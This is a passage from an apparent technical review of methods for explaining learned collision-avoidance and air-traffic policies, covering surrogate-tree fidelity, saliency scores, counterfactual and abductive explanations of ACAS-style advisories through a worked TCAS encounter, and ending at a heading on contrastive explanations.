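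With a decision every 12 seconds, a fidelity of 95.8 per cent means an average of one mismatch about every five minutes of flight, and 78.2 per cent means one about every 55 seconds. Software could compare the tree's action with the network's and hide the explanation when they differ, but this would not catch a tree that gives the right action for the wrong reason. Guo and colleagues judged for themselves whether the highlighted features were reasonable, and did not test the displays on pilots or controllers.

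### What average fidelity hides

The worked encounter shows how a small model can have high fidelity and still give poor advice where it matters. If only the relative altitude h varies, the intruder passes at h − 200 ft relative to the own aircraft's present level. A descent takes the own aircraft 375 ft below that level, and a climb takes it 375 ft above. The simplified TCAS rule therefore gives a descent if h is more than 200 ft and a climb if it is less.

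Now take the simplest possible tree as a surrogate. It has one question: is the intruder above? If so, descend; otherwise, climb. This sounds like common sense, and it gives the right answer in the original encounter, where h is 250 ft. It disagrees with the simplified rule only when h is between 0 and 200 ft, because the intruder then starts above the own aircraft but passes below it. (TCAS itself would side with the tree in the upper part of this band, because it avoids crossing altitudes when it can.)

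If h is equally likely to take any value between −1,000 and 1,000 ft, the tree and the policy disagree over 200 ft out of 2,000, so fidelity is 90 per cent. Among encounters that start within 200 ft of level, they disagree over 200 ft out of 400, so fidelity is 50 per cent, no better than chance. If h ranged over 5,000 ft in each direction, the same tree would have a fidelity of 98 per cent, because the average would include more distant traffic, on which the tree and the policy agree.

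An average is therefore of little use without the range of situations it covers and separate figures for the ones that matter. The ACAS Xu networks that Boniol and colleagues tested had the same weakness: they matched the tables far less often when the tables' advice was to manoeuvre.

Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally. At h = 190 ft, the tree's descent leaves a gap of 365 ft, while a climb would have left 385 ft, a difference of 20 ft. At h = 10 ft, the descent leaves 185 ft, while a climb would have left 565 ft, a difference of 380 ft.

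One of several ways to deal with this is to report a separate fidelity for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does. In the example with h between −1,000 and 1,000 ft, the leaf for "intruder below, climb" would have a fidelity of 100 per cent and the leaf for "intruder above, descend" 80 per cent. This shows the reader which half of the tree to doubt, but the 80 per cent is still an average over encounters at 50 ft, where the tree is always wrong, and at 800 ft, where it is always right.

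Another option is to change how the tree is trained. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes *VIPER*, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues that weights each error by how much worse the wrong action is than the best one. Training would then give more weight to errors at 10 ft than to errors at 190 ft. The method would suit ACAS X because the system's cost table already contains the cost of every wrong advisory.

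VIPER also trains the tree on situations that the tree itself would reach. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same technique, called DAgger, because a tree that controls something can make a small error, reach a situation that wasn't in its training data, and then make a larger error. This matters less for a tree that only explains, because the original policy still gives the advice and the situations that arise are the ones that policy leads to.

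The most effective way to repair the tree in the worked encounter is to use the question "Will the intruder pass above?" It gives the right answer for every value of h, so a tree with this one question has a fidelity of 100 per cent. To answer it, one has to multiply the intruder's vertical rate by tau and add the relative altitude.

### One highlighted feature, many weights

A soft tree can learn a better test because each of its nodes combines several features, but the display may then show the wrong reason for the advice.

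Suppose tau is always 20 seconds, relative altitude ranges over ±1,000 ft, and the intruder's vertical rate ranges over ±20 ft/s (±1,200 ft/min). A single soft node can copy the simplified rule perfectly by adding the relative altitude to 20 times the vertical rate. The altitude term can contribute up to 1,000 ft to the sum and the vertical-rate term up to 400 ft. After rescaling, the weight on relative altitude is 2.5 times the weight on vertical rate, so the display highlights relative altitude.

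In the original encounter, the pilot would see "descend" with relative altitude as the reason, which is acceptable. If the intruder starts 150 ft above instead, relative altitude contributes 150 to the sum and vertical rate contributes −200, so the total is −50 and the advice is to climb. The display still highlights relative altitude, even though it favours descending. The pilot would therefore see advice to climb towards an intruder because it is above. The real reason to climb is that the intruder is descending fast enough to pass below.

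The surrogate is right every time in this example, so no measure of fidelity would reveal the problem. The problem arises because the display ranks features by weight, while a feature's influence on a particular decision is its weight multiplied by its value. The weights do not change after training, so each node highlights the same feature in every situation. A tree with three levels has only four routes through its seven nodes, so it can highlight at most four different sets of features, whatever the traffic.

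Ranking by weight times value would help. With the intruder 150 ft above, the display would highlight the vertical rate, but it would still leave out the relative altitude, which the pilot needs to tell that the intruder will pass below. Guo and colleagues also offer a fuller plot that shows every weight as a coloured square, with up to 42 squares per node. They designed the simpler display because the complete tree contains too much information for an operator.

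Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) object more broadly in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that reading a soft tree's nodes gives only limited understanding, because the tree still passes its inputs through several layers of sums and nonlinear functions.

Ordinary trees avoid the difficulty because each node tests one feature, so the display can show the whole test. However, they imitate the policy less accurately. With three levels in sector A, switching from a soft to an ordinary tree reduced the match with D2MAV-NC from 90.8 to 76.6 per cent. One compromise, which Saulières describes from work by Silva and colleagues, is to train a soft tree and then convert it into an ordinary one. The converted trees performed well, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret than a neural network.

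### Scoring the inputs of one decision

A local explanation is easier to produce than a surrogate for the whole policy because it only has to hold near one situation. Guo and colleagues use a local method called the linearly estimated gradient (LEG) for certifiers and other analysts who have time to study a decision afterwards. LEG is a saliency method, meaning that it scores each input by how strongly a small change in that input affects the output.

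The analyst starts with the situation of interest, s₀, and shifts the position and speed of each aircraft by random amounts. Guo and colleagues did this 1,000 times. For each shifted situation s, the network gives the probability π(a|s) of an action a, such as speeding up. The analyst then looks for the set of scores g that best predicts how the probability changes, which means the set that minimises the average of

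[π(a|s) − π(a|s₀) − g · (s − s₀)]²

The solution has a simple estimate:

g = C⁻¹ × (1/n) × Σ [π(a|sᵢ) − π(a|s₀)] × (sᵢ − s₀)

where n is the number of samples, the sum runs over all of them, and C is the covariance matrix of the shifts, which describes how widely they spread. An input gets a high positive score if increasing it tends to make the action more likely, and a high negative score if increasing it tends to make the action less likely. Guo and colleagues kept every aircraft on its route and did not let the shifts carry the relevant aircraft past an intersection, because that could change which aircraft the network takes into account.

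In one case from sector B, with 27 aircraft in the airspace, the network's advice to aircraft 18 was to hold its speed. Aircraft 14, just ahead, was its nearest neighbour but had a low score, while aircraft 22, behind, had a high one. Guo and colleagues point out that aircraft 18 was slower than all its intruders, so the ones behind were catching up while the ones ahead were pulling away. The direction of the scores also made sense, since moving aircraft 22 closer made speeding up more likely and moving aircraft 14 closer made slowing down more likely. Another group of three aircraft on one route showed the same pattern.

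They then examined four pairs of aircraft approaching a shared intersection. In three pairs, the closer aircraft sped up and the other held its speed or slowed down. In the fourth, both sped up. The aircraft that broke the pattern had high scores for two additional aircraft, and Guo and colleagues concluded that it was keeping ahead of those two. This is a good use of the method because it gives an analyst who finds an exception a lead on where to look.

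A low score means only that small changes would not affect the advice, so even an aircraft that caused the advisory can score low. Suppose the intruder in the worked encounter is 700 ft above. The simplified rule advises a descent, as it would for any h above 200 ft. Shifting the intruder by up to 100 ft does not change the advice, so every score is zero, even though this intruder is the only reason for the advisory. The nearest aircraft in sector B might have scored low for the same reason.

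The score also depends on the size of the shifts. With the intruder at its original 250 ft, shifts of up to 40 ft give a score of zero, because the advice never changes. Shifts of up to 100 ft give a score of 0.56 percentage points per foot, and shifts of up to 1,000 ft give 0.07. The range of shifts matters less for a network whose probabilities change gradually, but an analyst still needs to know it before comparing scores.

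Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) used saliency for a simpler task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. Their network steers one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles, in turns of 5 degrees. They calculated how the expected reward of the best action changes with each input. The zone's coordinates scored highest while the aircraft was passing it, and the target's scored highest near the end. They interpret this as a shift in priorities from safety to reaching the goal.

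The scores should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the no-fly zone is always in the centre of the grid, so the network could not learn what would happen if it moved, and the scores for its coordinates may be an accident of training. Second, the scores measure how inputs affect the value of the best action, which indicates how promising the situation is. An input that raises the value of a left turn and a right turn equally would score high without affecting the choice between them.

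Saliency maps remain popular for air traffic. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) combines them with heat maps of actions and SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output.

### Trees of likely future advice

Mern and colleagues built a different kind of tree, whose branches show what the policy is likely to do next. They designed it for people who must approve or carry out a system's recommendations and may want to know what is likely to follow the first step before they commit to it.

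To build the tree, a computer starts with many copies of the present situation, applies the policy's action to all of them and simulates one step. Because the simulation includes chance, the copies end up in different situations. The computer groups them by the action the policy would take next, and each group becomes a branch. If there would be too many branches, it moves the copies from the rarer groups to the remaining branch whose action reduces their expected value least. It repeats these steps on each branch until the branch reaches a depth limit or contains too few copies. Each node shows an action, the probability of reaching it, its expected value and some of the situations that lead to it. If sensors are imperfect, the copies can start from a range of possible situations.

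For the worked encounter, such a tree might start with "descend at 1,500 ft/min". The descent might continue in 85 per cent of the simulated futures and change to a climb in the other 15 per cent (both figures are invented), mostly when the intruder starts to descend faster. A pilot who had studied the tree in training would know that a reversal was possible and what would cause it. The tree doesn't show why a descent was better than a climb.

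The method needs a simulator and either a probability or a value for each action. The designers of ACAS X have a simulator in their model of aircraft motion and a value for each action in their cost table. But Mern and colleagues tested the method on other tasks. They measured how much performance fell when the tree restricted the policy's choices, which is not the same as fidelity.

In a task of planning vaccine deliveries to several cities, performance fell by 1.6 per cent with the trees and by 23 per cent with LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear formula around one situation. In a simple grid world, the trees' loss was zero when every move succeeded, 4.4 per cent when 90 per cent of moves succeeded, and 8 per cent when 70 per cent did. Mern and colleagues conclude that the trees suit tasks with little randomness. This is a concern for collision avoidance, where the main difficulty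 is that the intruder may act unexpectedly.

### Larger trees and higher fidelity

Ordinary trees can match a policy more closely if they are larger and have better features. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used ordinary trees to copy networks that guide small teams of simulated drones towards targets on a 20 by 20 grid. The trees reached a fidelity of 97.9 per cent for teams of five. They had 15 levels and about 1,800 inner nodes.

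| Levels | Fidelity | Inner nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not stated |
| 12 | 95.4% | not stated |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

The choice of features mattered more than the tree's size. With only the drones' raw observations, a tree of 15 levels reached 78.2 per cent. The rest of the gain came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range. Whether the intruder will pass above is the same kind of feature.

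Farooq and Iqbal intended the full 1,800-node model to be checked by a verification program, not read by people. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the parts that lead to collision-prone leaves. Each part has 8 to 15 nodes, which is short enough to discuss in a certification meeting, though they did not test this on people.

They also looked at where the tree and the network disagreed, which few others do. Of the disagreements, 68 per cent occurred in crowded areas and only 7 per cent when another drone was within two cells. The tree could still disagree with the network more often at close range than elsewhere, because such situations may be rare. If they made up 1 per cent of all situations, fidelity in them would be about 85 per cent.

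High fidelity also guarantees little about safety over a whole flight. Farooq and Iqbal show that the network's collision probability is at most the tree's collision probability plus the product of the disagreement rate and the number of steps. With 2.1 per cent disagreement and 200 steps, this limit is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. They therefore relied on simulation, where the collision probability was 0.2 per cent for the network and 0.3 per cent for the tree.

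Work on ACAS Xu itself has produced exact or checkable descriptions that are even harder to read. The decision diagram that Boniol and colleagues built for one of the five tables has 483,638 nodes. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules that lead to each advisory of an ACAS Xu network, but states them in terms of neuron values inside the network. Such rules might help an engineer check the network, but a pilot would learn nothing about the encounter from them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions. A shield may allow several actions in the same situation, and trees that represent these options become too large to explain anything in practice.

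### Whether people can read the trees

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers often use other measures to estimate how easy a policy is to understand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves in a decision tree. It finds that cutting branches off a tree can simplify it at first without reducing performance, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people understand the smaller tree better. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy to estimate how easily a person could work through it by hand.

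The ACAS Xu diagrams show the limits of such substitutes. On a desktop computer, the diagram took an average of 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the neural networks, but it needed 2.8 MB of memory, compared with only 0.5 MB for the networks. Its speed suggests that it should be easier to read than the networks, but its size suggests that it should be harder.

Some researchers have tested decision trees on people, though not in aviation. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning saw a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree. *ReShap* (2026) includes a similar test with four questions. Each question gives the values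 of three numbered features, such as 6909.615 for "Feature 2".

These tests measure whether people can follow a path through a tree, so even a perfect score would not show that they could predict the original policy. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the tree played better than the network it came from, so the two must sometimes have chosen different actions. A participant who trusted the tree had no particular reason to trust the network.

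For collision avoidance, a more useful test would have pilots study a tree and then predict what the real system would advise in new encounters, many of them difficult. Pilots who had learned "intruder above, descend; otherwise climb" would do well with distant traffic but get half of the near-level encounters wrong, and they would probably be equally confident in both.

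## Counterfactuals: what would have changed the advice

A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest situation in which the policy would have given different advice, such as "If the intruder had been 60 ft lower, the advice would have been to climb." It shows the pilot how close the encounter was to the boundary between a climb and a descent, and a pilot who knows this is less likely to misjudge similar encounters. The explanation doesn't require simplifying the policy, and anyone who can run the policy on the altered situation can check it.

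### The formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 who would have received it with £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for the altered situation x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

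where x is the actual situation, f(x′) is the policy's output for the altered one, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two situations. The first term penalises situations that do not produce the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. The computer starts with a small λ and increases it until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck on a poor answer, Wachter and colleagues repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

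The worked encounter shows the effect of λ. Let f be the gap that a climb would leave minus the gap that a descent would leave, which here is 325 − 425 = −100 ft. The advice changes when f passes zero. Suppose that only the intruder's altitude may change and that each 100 ft of change adds 1 to the total being minimized. With λ = 0.00001, the total is smallest when nothing changes. With λ = 0.0001, it is smallest when the intruder is 37.5 ft lower, and with λ = 0.001, when the intruder is 48.75 ft lower. As λ increases further, the answer approaches the true boundary of 50 ft.

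### Three ways to flip the worked encounter

In the worked encounter, the simplified TCAS rule switches from a descent to a climb if the intruder would pass below the own aircraft's present level instead of 50 ft above it. Any one of three changes is enough:

| Input | Actual value | Advice becomes "climb" | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 250 ft | below 200 ft | just over 50 ft lower |
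| Intruder's rate of descent | 600 ft/min | above 750 ft/min | just over 150 ft/min faster |
| Tau | 20 s | above 25 s | just over 5 s longer |

These are changes in the sense of the advisory. A smaller change in the situation could be enough to alter the advice in another way, such as the rate of descent. Suppose the rule requires 400 ft of separation and a descent at 1,500 ft/min gives 425 ft. If the intruder were just over 25 ft lower, the advice would be a steeper descent. The question "what would have changed the advice?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative advice.

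The answers also hold only for the policy that produced them. TCAS is biased against crossing the intruder's altitude, and below 5,000 ft it allows a descent that leaves 300 ft of vertical separation. Under the same assumptions about the pilot, the intruder would have to be more than 125 ft lower, or descend more than 375 ft/min faster, for TCAS to advise a climb instead. Increasing tau would not change the advice, because the own aircraft descends faster than the intruder and extra time only widens the gap. A pilot who learned the table above would therefore be wrong about TCAS on all three inputs. For ACAS X, someone would have to work out the necessary changes from the cost table.

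### The smallest change depends on the units

The table does not show which of the three changes is smallest, because feet, feet per minute and seconds have no common unit. To compare them, one has to divide each change by a scale, and the choice of scales determines the winner:

| Scales (altitude, vertical rate, tau) | Altitude | Vertical rate | Tau | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft, 500 ft/min, 10 s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Vertical rate |
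| 200 ft, 100 ft/min, 5 s | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | Altitude |
| 100 ft, 300 ft/min, 20 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Tau |

With suitable scales, any of the three can become "the" explanation of the same descent.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. When they measured the size of changes by plain squared distance, the answer for one student was to lower a grade average of 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even this change counted as small.

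They recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary in the data, and adding up the results. With this measure, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, from 48.0 to 32.4. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, which makes them easier to understand.

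Dividing each change by the median absolute deviation makes its size depend on which encounters are in the data. If intruders are spread evenly over 1,000 ft above and below the own aircraft, the median absolute deviation is 500 ft and a change of 50 ft counts as 0.1. If they are spread over 5,000 ft in each direction, the same change counts as 0.02. Adding vertically distant traffic to the data therefore makes altitude more likely to appear in explanations of close encounters.

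A physical scale, such as the time an intruder needs to make each change, would be less arbitrary. In the model behind VerticalCAS, an intruder can change its vertical speed by 4 ft/s each second, so it could descend 150 ft/min faster after about 0.6 seconds, but it would need about five seconds of the same acceleration to be 50 ft lower than expected. By this measure, the vertical rate is the input to watch. Wachter and colleagues note that the mathematically nearest change isn't always the most helpful, and that it also matters how easily an input can change and how likely the change is.

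### Changes that are too small or impossible

Some transponders report altitude only to the nearest 100 ft, so the reported altitude can be wrong by up to 50 ft. Suppose the pilot's own aircraft is at 4,000 ft and the intruder is at 4,240 ft. The intruder's transponder reports 4,200 ft, which is exactly on the boundary between advising a descent and advising a climb. Smoothing successive reports reduces the error but does not remove it. "If the intruder had been just over 50 ft lower" may therefore describe an encounter that the system could not have distinguished from the real one. The counterfactual is still useful to an engineer because it shows that the choice between a climb and a descent was very close.

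Changing tau poses a different problem, because tau can't change unless the range or the closing speed does. If an intruder is approaching head-on at a closing speed of 900 knots, raising tau from 20 to 25 seconds means putting it 1.25 nautical miles further away or reducing the closing speed to 720 knots.

The counterfactual "tau just over five seconds longer" describes a different encounter, in which the intruder is already down to 250 ft above the own aircraft with 25 seconds left. It does not describe the same encounter five seconds earlier. At that point the intruder was 300 ft above and still going to pass 50 ft above the own aircraft's level, so the rule would still have given a descent.

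Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, call a counterfactual feasible if it respects the causal relations between the inputs. They point out that the original formula does not exclude infeasible advice, such as obtaining a master's degree without getting older. Wachter and colleagues defend treating the inputs as independent because people often want to check their records for errors, which can affect one entry at a time, and because causal models of human lives are hard to build. The first reason also applies to investigators who suspect a faulty altitude report. The second is weaker for aircraft, because engineers already have a model of how aircraft move and could use it to restrict the search to encounters that can happen.

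Ferrario and Loi call a counterfactual actionable if the person who receives it can reasonably bring it about. Actionability is the main attraction of counterfactuals for a loan applicant, but a pilot controls only their own aircraft, not the intruder. If the pilot's aircraft had already been climbing at just over 600 ft/min, the simplified rule would have advised a climb, but knowing this hardly helps someone who has just heard "descend". Counterfactuals are useful to pilots mostly because they show how firm the advice was.

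### A changed input, action or history

Questions that begin with "what if" can ask for quite different calculations:

- **Changed input:** "What if the intruder had been 60 ft lower?" Someone runs the policy once on the altered situation and reads off the advice.
- **Changed action:** "What if the pilot had climbed?" The situation stays the same, and someone has to predict what would have happened next. A comparison of two manoeuvres rests on this kind of prediction.
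- **Changed history:** "What if the system had advised a climb eight seconds ago?" Everything since then may be different, so someone has to replay the encounter from that moment, as when looking for the event that would have prevented a near collision in a simulation.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) argues that the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, which covers only changed inputs, does not transfer directly to policies that make a sequence of decisions. Such decisions also depend on goals and plans, so a different input is only one of several possible reasons for a different action.

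Changing a single input can imply a different history, as the previous advisory in VerticalCAS shows. A computer could change this input from "none" to "climb at 1,500 ft/min" and leave the others as they were. But if the pilot had received that advisory eight seconds ago and responded after five seconds, the pilot's aircraft would now be climbing and 75 ft higher. With the other inputs unchanged, the counterfactual describes a pilot who has not responded.

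A counterfactual does not reliably predict a reversal. Suppose ACAS X advises a pilot to descend, but would have advised a climb if the intruder had been descending 160 ft/min faster. If the intruder then starts to descend that much faster, ACAS X may not switch to "climb", because it penalizes reversing its previous advisory and the pilot's aircraft may already be descending.

Counterfactuals can also become wrong when the system changes. Ferrario and Loi describe people who follow a bank's advice, apply again and are refused again because the bank has since retrained its model. An aircraft's logic changes less often, but a boundary a pilot learned from one version may be wrong for the next, or for another aircraft in the same fleet that carries TCAS instead of ACAS Xa.

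### Counterfactuals for learned driving policies

Driving policies that work from images present a further difficulty. If a computer applies the formula directly to the pixels, it tends to find tiny changes that people can't see but that fool the network. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, avoided this with a surrogate:

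1. They trained a network, the teacher, to drive using the last four bird's-eye images of the road.
2. They trained a much smaller network, the student, to imitate the teacher using only a list of the vehicles' positions and speeds.
3. They applied the formula to the student, looking for the smallest change in the list that would produce a chosen alternative action.
4. They converted the altered list back into images and checked that the teacher also took that action.

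They tested this on simulated highway and roundabout driving and on the video game Pong, with teachers that they had trained by three different algorithms. These are the percentages of counterfactuals that passed the final check:

| Training algorithm | Highway | Roundabout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 97.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| DQN | 87.4 | 60.6 | 89.3 |
| PPO | 97.4 | 86.8 | 91.8 |

On the roundabout, almost 40 per cent of the counterfactuals for the DQN policy failed the check, although the students earned 89 to 94 per cent of the teacher's reward there. Here too, good performance does not prove fidelity, so the check is essential.

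The results also depended heavily on λ. For the PPO policy on the highway, the share that passed fell from 97.4 per cent at λ = 0.99 to 84 per cent at 0.5 and 22 per cent at 0.1. With a low λ, the search gives more weight to keeping the change small than to finding one that works, as in the altitude example above.

A rival method that generates new images did better in some cases. It reached 99.8 per cent for the DQN policy on the highway, but it altered 99 per cent of the pixels, so it's hard to tell which change mattered. The method with the student altered 1.8 per cent.

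Samadi and colleagues also used counterfactuals to find the time to collision at which a policy would choose a different action. In one highway scene, all three policies chose to speed up, but the counterfactuals revealed a difference that an engineer could not have seen from the chosen action alone. The A2C policy would change lanes only if the time to collision with the car ahead was extremely short, while the DQN policy kept a larger margin.

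They then fitted a decision tree to many counterfactuals and published two of the resulting rules for the PPO policy:

- Move right if the time to collision is below 7.34 s on the left, 5.96 s ahead and 9.64 s on the right.
- Move left if it is below 10.48 s on the left, 4.23 s ahead and 3.5 s on the right.

If the times are 5 s on the left, 4 s ahead and 3 s on the right, both rules apply and contradict each other. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are considerably simplified. Their examples illustrate single decisions persuasively, but the rules would need correction before being used to predict the policy. The researchers did not test the examples or the rules on drivers.

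### What would have lowered the risk on the road

*Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings of real traffic to build models that estimate the risk another road user poses to a self-driving car 1, 3 or 5 seconds ahead. The models don't recommend a manoeuvre. The researchers used 300 scenes recorded by the company Lyft, each about 25 seconds long, and kept back a fifth of the data for testing. Some models predicted whether a road user would be high risk, defined as within 10 metres of the car at the chosen time. Others predicted a continuous risk score, which rose as the distance shrank.

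The models are decision trees and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. To build a counterfactual, the program starts at the leaf that gave the prediction and looks for the nearest leaf with a different result. It finds the node where the two paths separate, reverses the condition there, and adds any further conditions on the way to the new leaf. For a random forest, it does this with one tree that it selects to represent the rest.

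In one case, a forest predicted that a nearby vehicle's risk would be 0.49 one second later. According to the counterfactual, the risk would fall below 0.3 if the vehicle's speed were above 6.8 m/s and one other condition held. When the researchers set the speed to 7 m/s, the predicted risk fell to 0.26. They explain that a faster vehicle would have moved further ahead of the car.

Another counterfactual for the same vehicle is much less sensible. The vehicle was travelling at less than 5.2 m/s (19 km/h), and to count as low risk one second later it would have had to exceed 23.5 m/s (85 km/h). The change is "nearest" only in that the two leaves are close together in the tree. The inputs also include the relative speed of the two vehicles and the time to collision, which both depend on the vehicle's speed. Changing only the speed therefore has the same fault as changing only tau.

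The more readable models were less accurate. For the continuous score at one second, the forest accounted for 92 per cent of the variation and the single tree for 51 per cent. At five seconds, the figures were 75 and 37 per cent. Nahata and colleagues intended the explanations for developers and engineers, and evaluated them by inspecting them themselves, without a user study.

### Inputs that settle the advice

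Counterfactuals identify changes that would alter the advice, while abductive explanations identify facts that are enough to guarantee it. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an abductive explanation as a set of inputs that, when held at their actual values, keep the output the same whatever values the other inputs take. The definition also requires that removing any input from the set would break this guarantee.

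If the intruder in the worked encounter were 250 ft above but flying level, it would pass above the own aircraft at any tau. Relative altitude and vertical rate would then be enough to determine the sense, as long as the pilot had time to respond, and the pilot could learn that the timing didn't matter. In the actual encounter, however, a large enough change in any of the three inputs can reverse the sense, so the set of inputs that determines it contains all three, and the pilot learns very little from it.

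Huang and Marques-Silva therefore consider only situations within a certain distance of the actual one. The answer then depends on that distance:

| Largest changes considered | Inputs that settle the sense |
|---|---|
| 20 ft, 50 ft/min, 1 s | None needed |
| 20 ft, 100 ft/min, 2 s | Vertical rate alone, or altitude and tau together |
| 40 ft, 100 ft/min, 4 s | Any two of the three |
| No limit | All three |

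The second row also shows how these sets relate to counterfactuals. Within those limits, the sense flips if vertical rate changes together with either altitude or tau. Ruling out both possibilities requires fixing at least one input from each pair, so fixing vertical rate is enough, as is fixing both altitude and tau. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this relation always holds, so a computer that has found all the minimal sets of one kind can derive those of the other.

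An everyday reason such as "because the intruder is 250 ft above" is neither of these. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a stricter kind of reason, a part of the actual situation that cannot change in any way without changing the decision. The altitude fails this test, because the advice would still be to descend if the intruder were 300 ft above. They prove that no method can always find such a reason. In this example, one exists only if the description of the situation includes a more suitable fact, such as "the intruder will pass above". Adding the question of whether it will pass above also repaired the small tree.

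### Minimal sets for the ACAS Xu networks

Huang and Marques-Silva computed their explanations for 45 public ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns. Each network has 300 internal units and five inputs: range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds. The procedure starts with all five inputs fixed and lets them vary one at a time. After each change, a verification program searches for a situation within the chosen distance that would get different advice. If the program finds one, or cannot decide within 80 minutes, the procedure fixes that input again. Fixing an input after a timeout keeps the guarantee but may leave more inputs fixed than necessary.

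They took three random situations for each network and used two distances, 0.05 and 0.1, on inputs that they had put on a common scale. If that scale is the full span of each input, as is usual for these networks, 0.1 is about 6,000 ft of range. Their detailed results give the following counts:

| Inputs in the set | Distance 0.05 | Distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 26 | 38 |
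| 3 | 15 | 23 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 135 | 135 |

The sets are short enough to read, but at a distance of 0.05 the set was empty in almost half of the cases. An empty set means that nothing within that distance would change the advice, which is reassuring about the network's stability but does not explain why it gave the advice.

The median run time was 27 seconds at a distance of 0.05 and about eight minutes at 0.1, where the slowest case took more than four and a half hours. At 0.1, the verification program timed out at least once in 29 of the 135 cases, so the sets of inputs found in those cases may include unnecessary ones. The method is fast enough for certification or an investigation, but too slow for the cockpit.

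Without a limit on distance, the calculation is much harder. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) explains that with the limit, existing verification tools can compute an explanation, but it no longer holds for all situations. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods that guarantee explanations without unnecessary inputs scale only to networks of 20 to 60 units.

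The explanations also cannot include the previous advisory or tau, even if one of them was the reason for the advice. Neither is an input to any network, because there is a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of tau (*UR4NNV*, 2024). Huang and Marques-Silva also report only how many inputs each set contains, not which ones, and random situations may have little in common with real encounters.

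In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) identified inputs that were enough to determine the advice. They looked for patterns of active and inactive units in one ACAS Xu network that always lead to the same advice, and then for the inputs that guarantee such a pattern. In one example, the intruder is 48,608 ft directly behind the own aircraft, on an almost opposite heading. That distance, direction and heading were enough for "clear of conflict", whatever the two speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them. It also makes intuitive sense, because the aircraft are flying apart and so their speeds don't matter.

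This statement is narrow because it applies only to exact values, so Gopinath and colleagues also looked for ranges. One box of such ranges covers distances from 31,900 to 37,976 ft and bearings from about 96 to 144 degrees, where the advice is again "clear of conflict". Ranges like these are closer to something an instructor could teach, but this box holds only for one relative heading and one intruder speed.

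None of these studies explained the logic that aircraft carry, since even the ACAS Xu networks are prototypes. A direct test on an open cost table, such as the one in VerticalCAS, would be fairly simple. A computer can search outwards from the current situation until the advisory with the lowest cost changes, without a student network or a verification program. The search would have to interpolate the costs, as ACAS X does, because the 65 altitudes in the VerticalCAS table are on average 250 ft apart and a change of 50 ft could easily fall between two of them.

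## Contrastive explanations: why this manoeuvre and not another

A pilot who hears "descend" when a climb looked just as good may wonder why the system did not advise climbing. A contrastive explanation explains the choice by comparing the two manoeuvres. The manoeuvre the system chose is called the fact, and the alternative the person has in mind is called the foil. The comparison keeps the situation fixed and changes only the manoeuvre, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the situation until the advice changes.

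A pilot learns little from an explanation that doesn't address the alternative they have in mind (the foil). In the worked encounter, a reason for descending instead of climbing has to involve a difference between the two, such as the 425 ft of separation that a descent leaves, compared with 325 ft for a climb. A reason for descending instead of staying level is that the intruder would otherwise pass only 50 ft away.

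Contrastive explanations suit systems that select manoeuvres by comparing costs, because these systems have already calculated the costs of the alternatives. Researchers have tried contrastive explanations with ships' officers.

### A ship planner with seven costs

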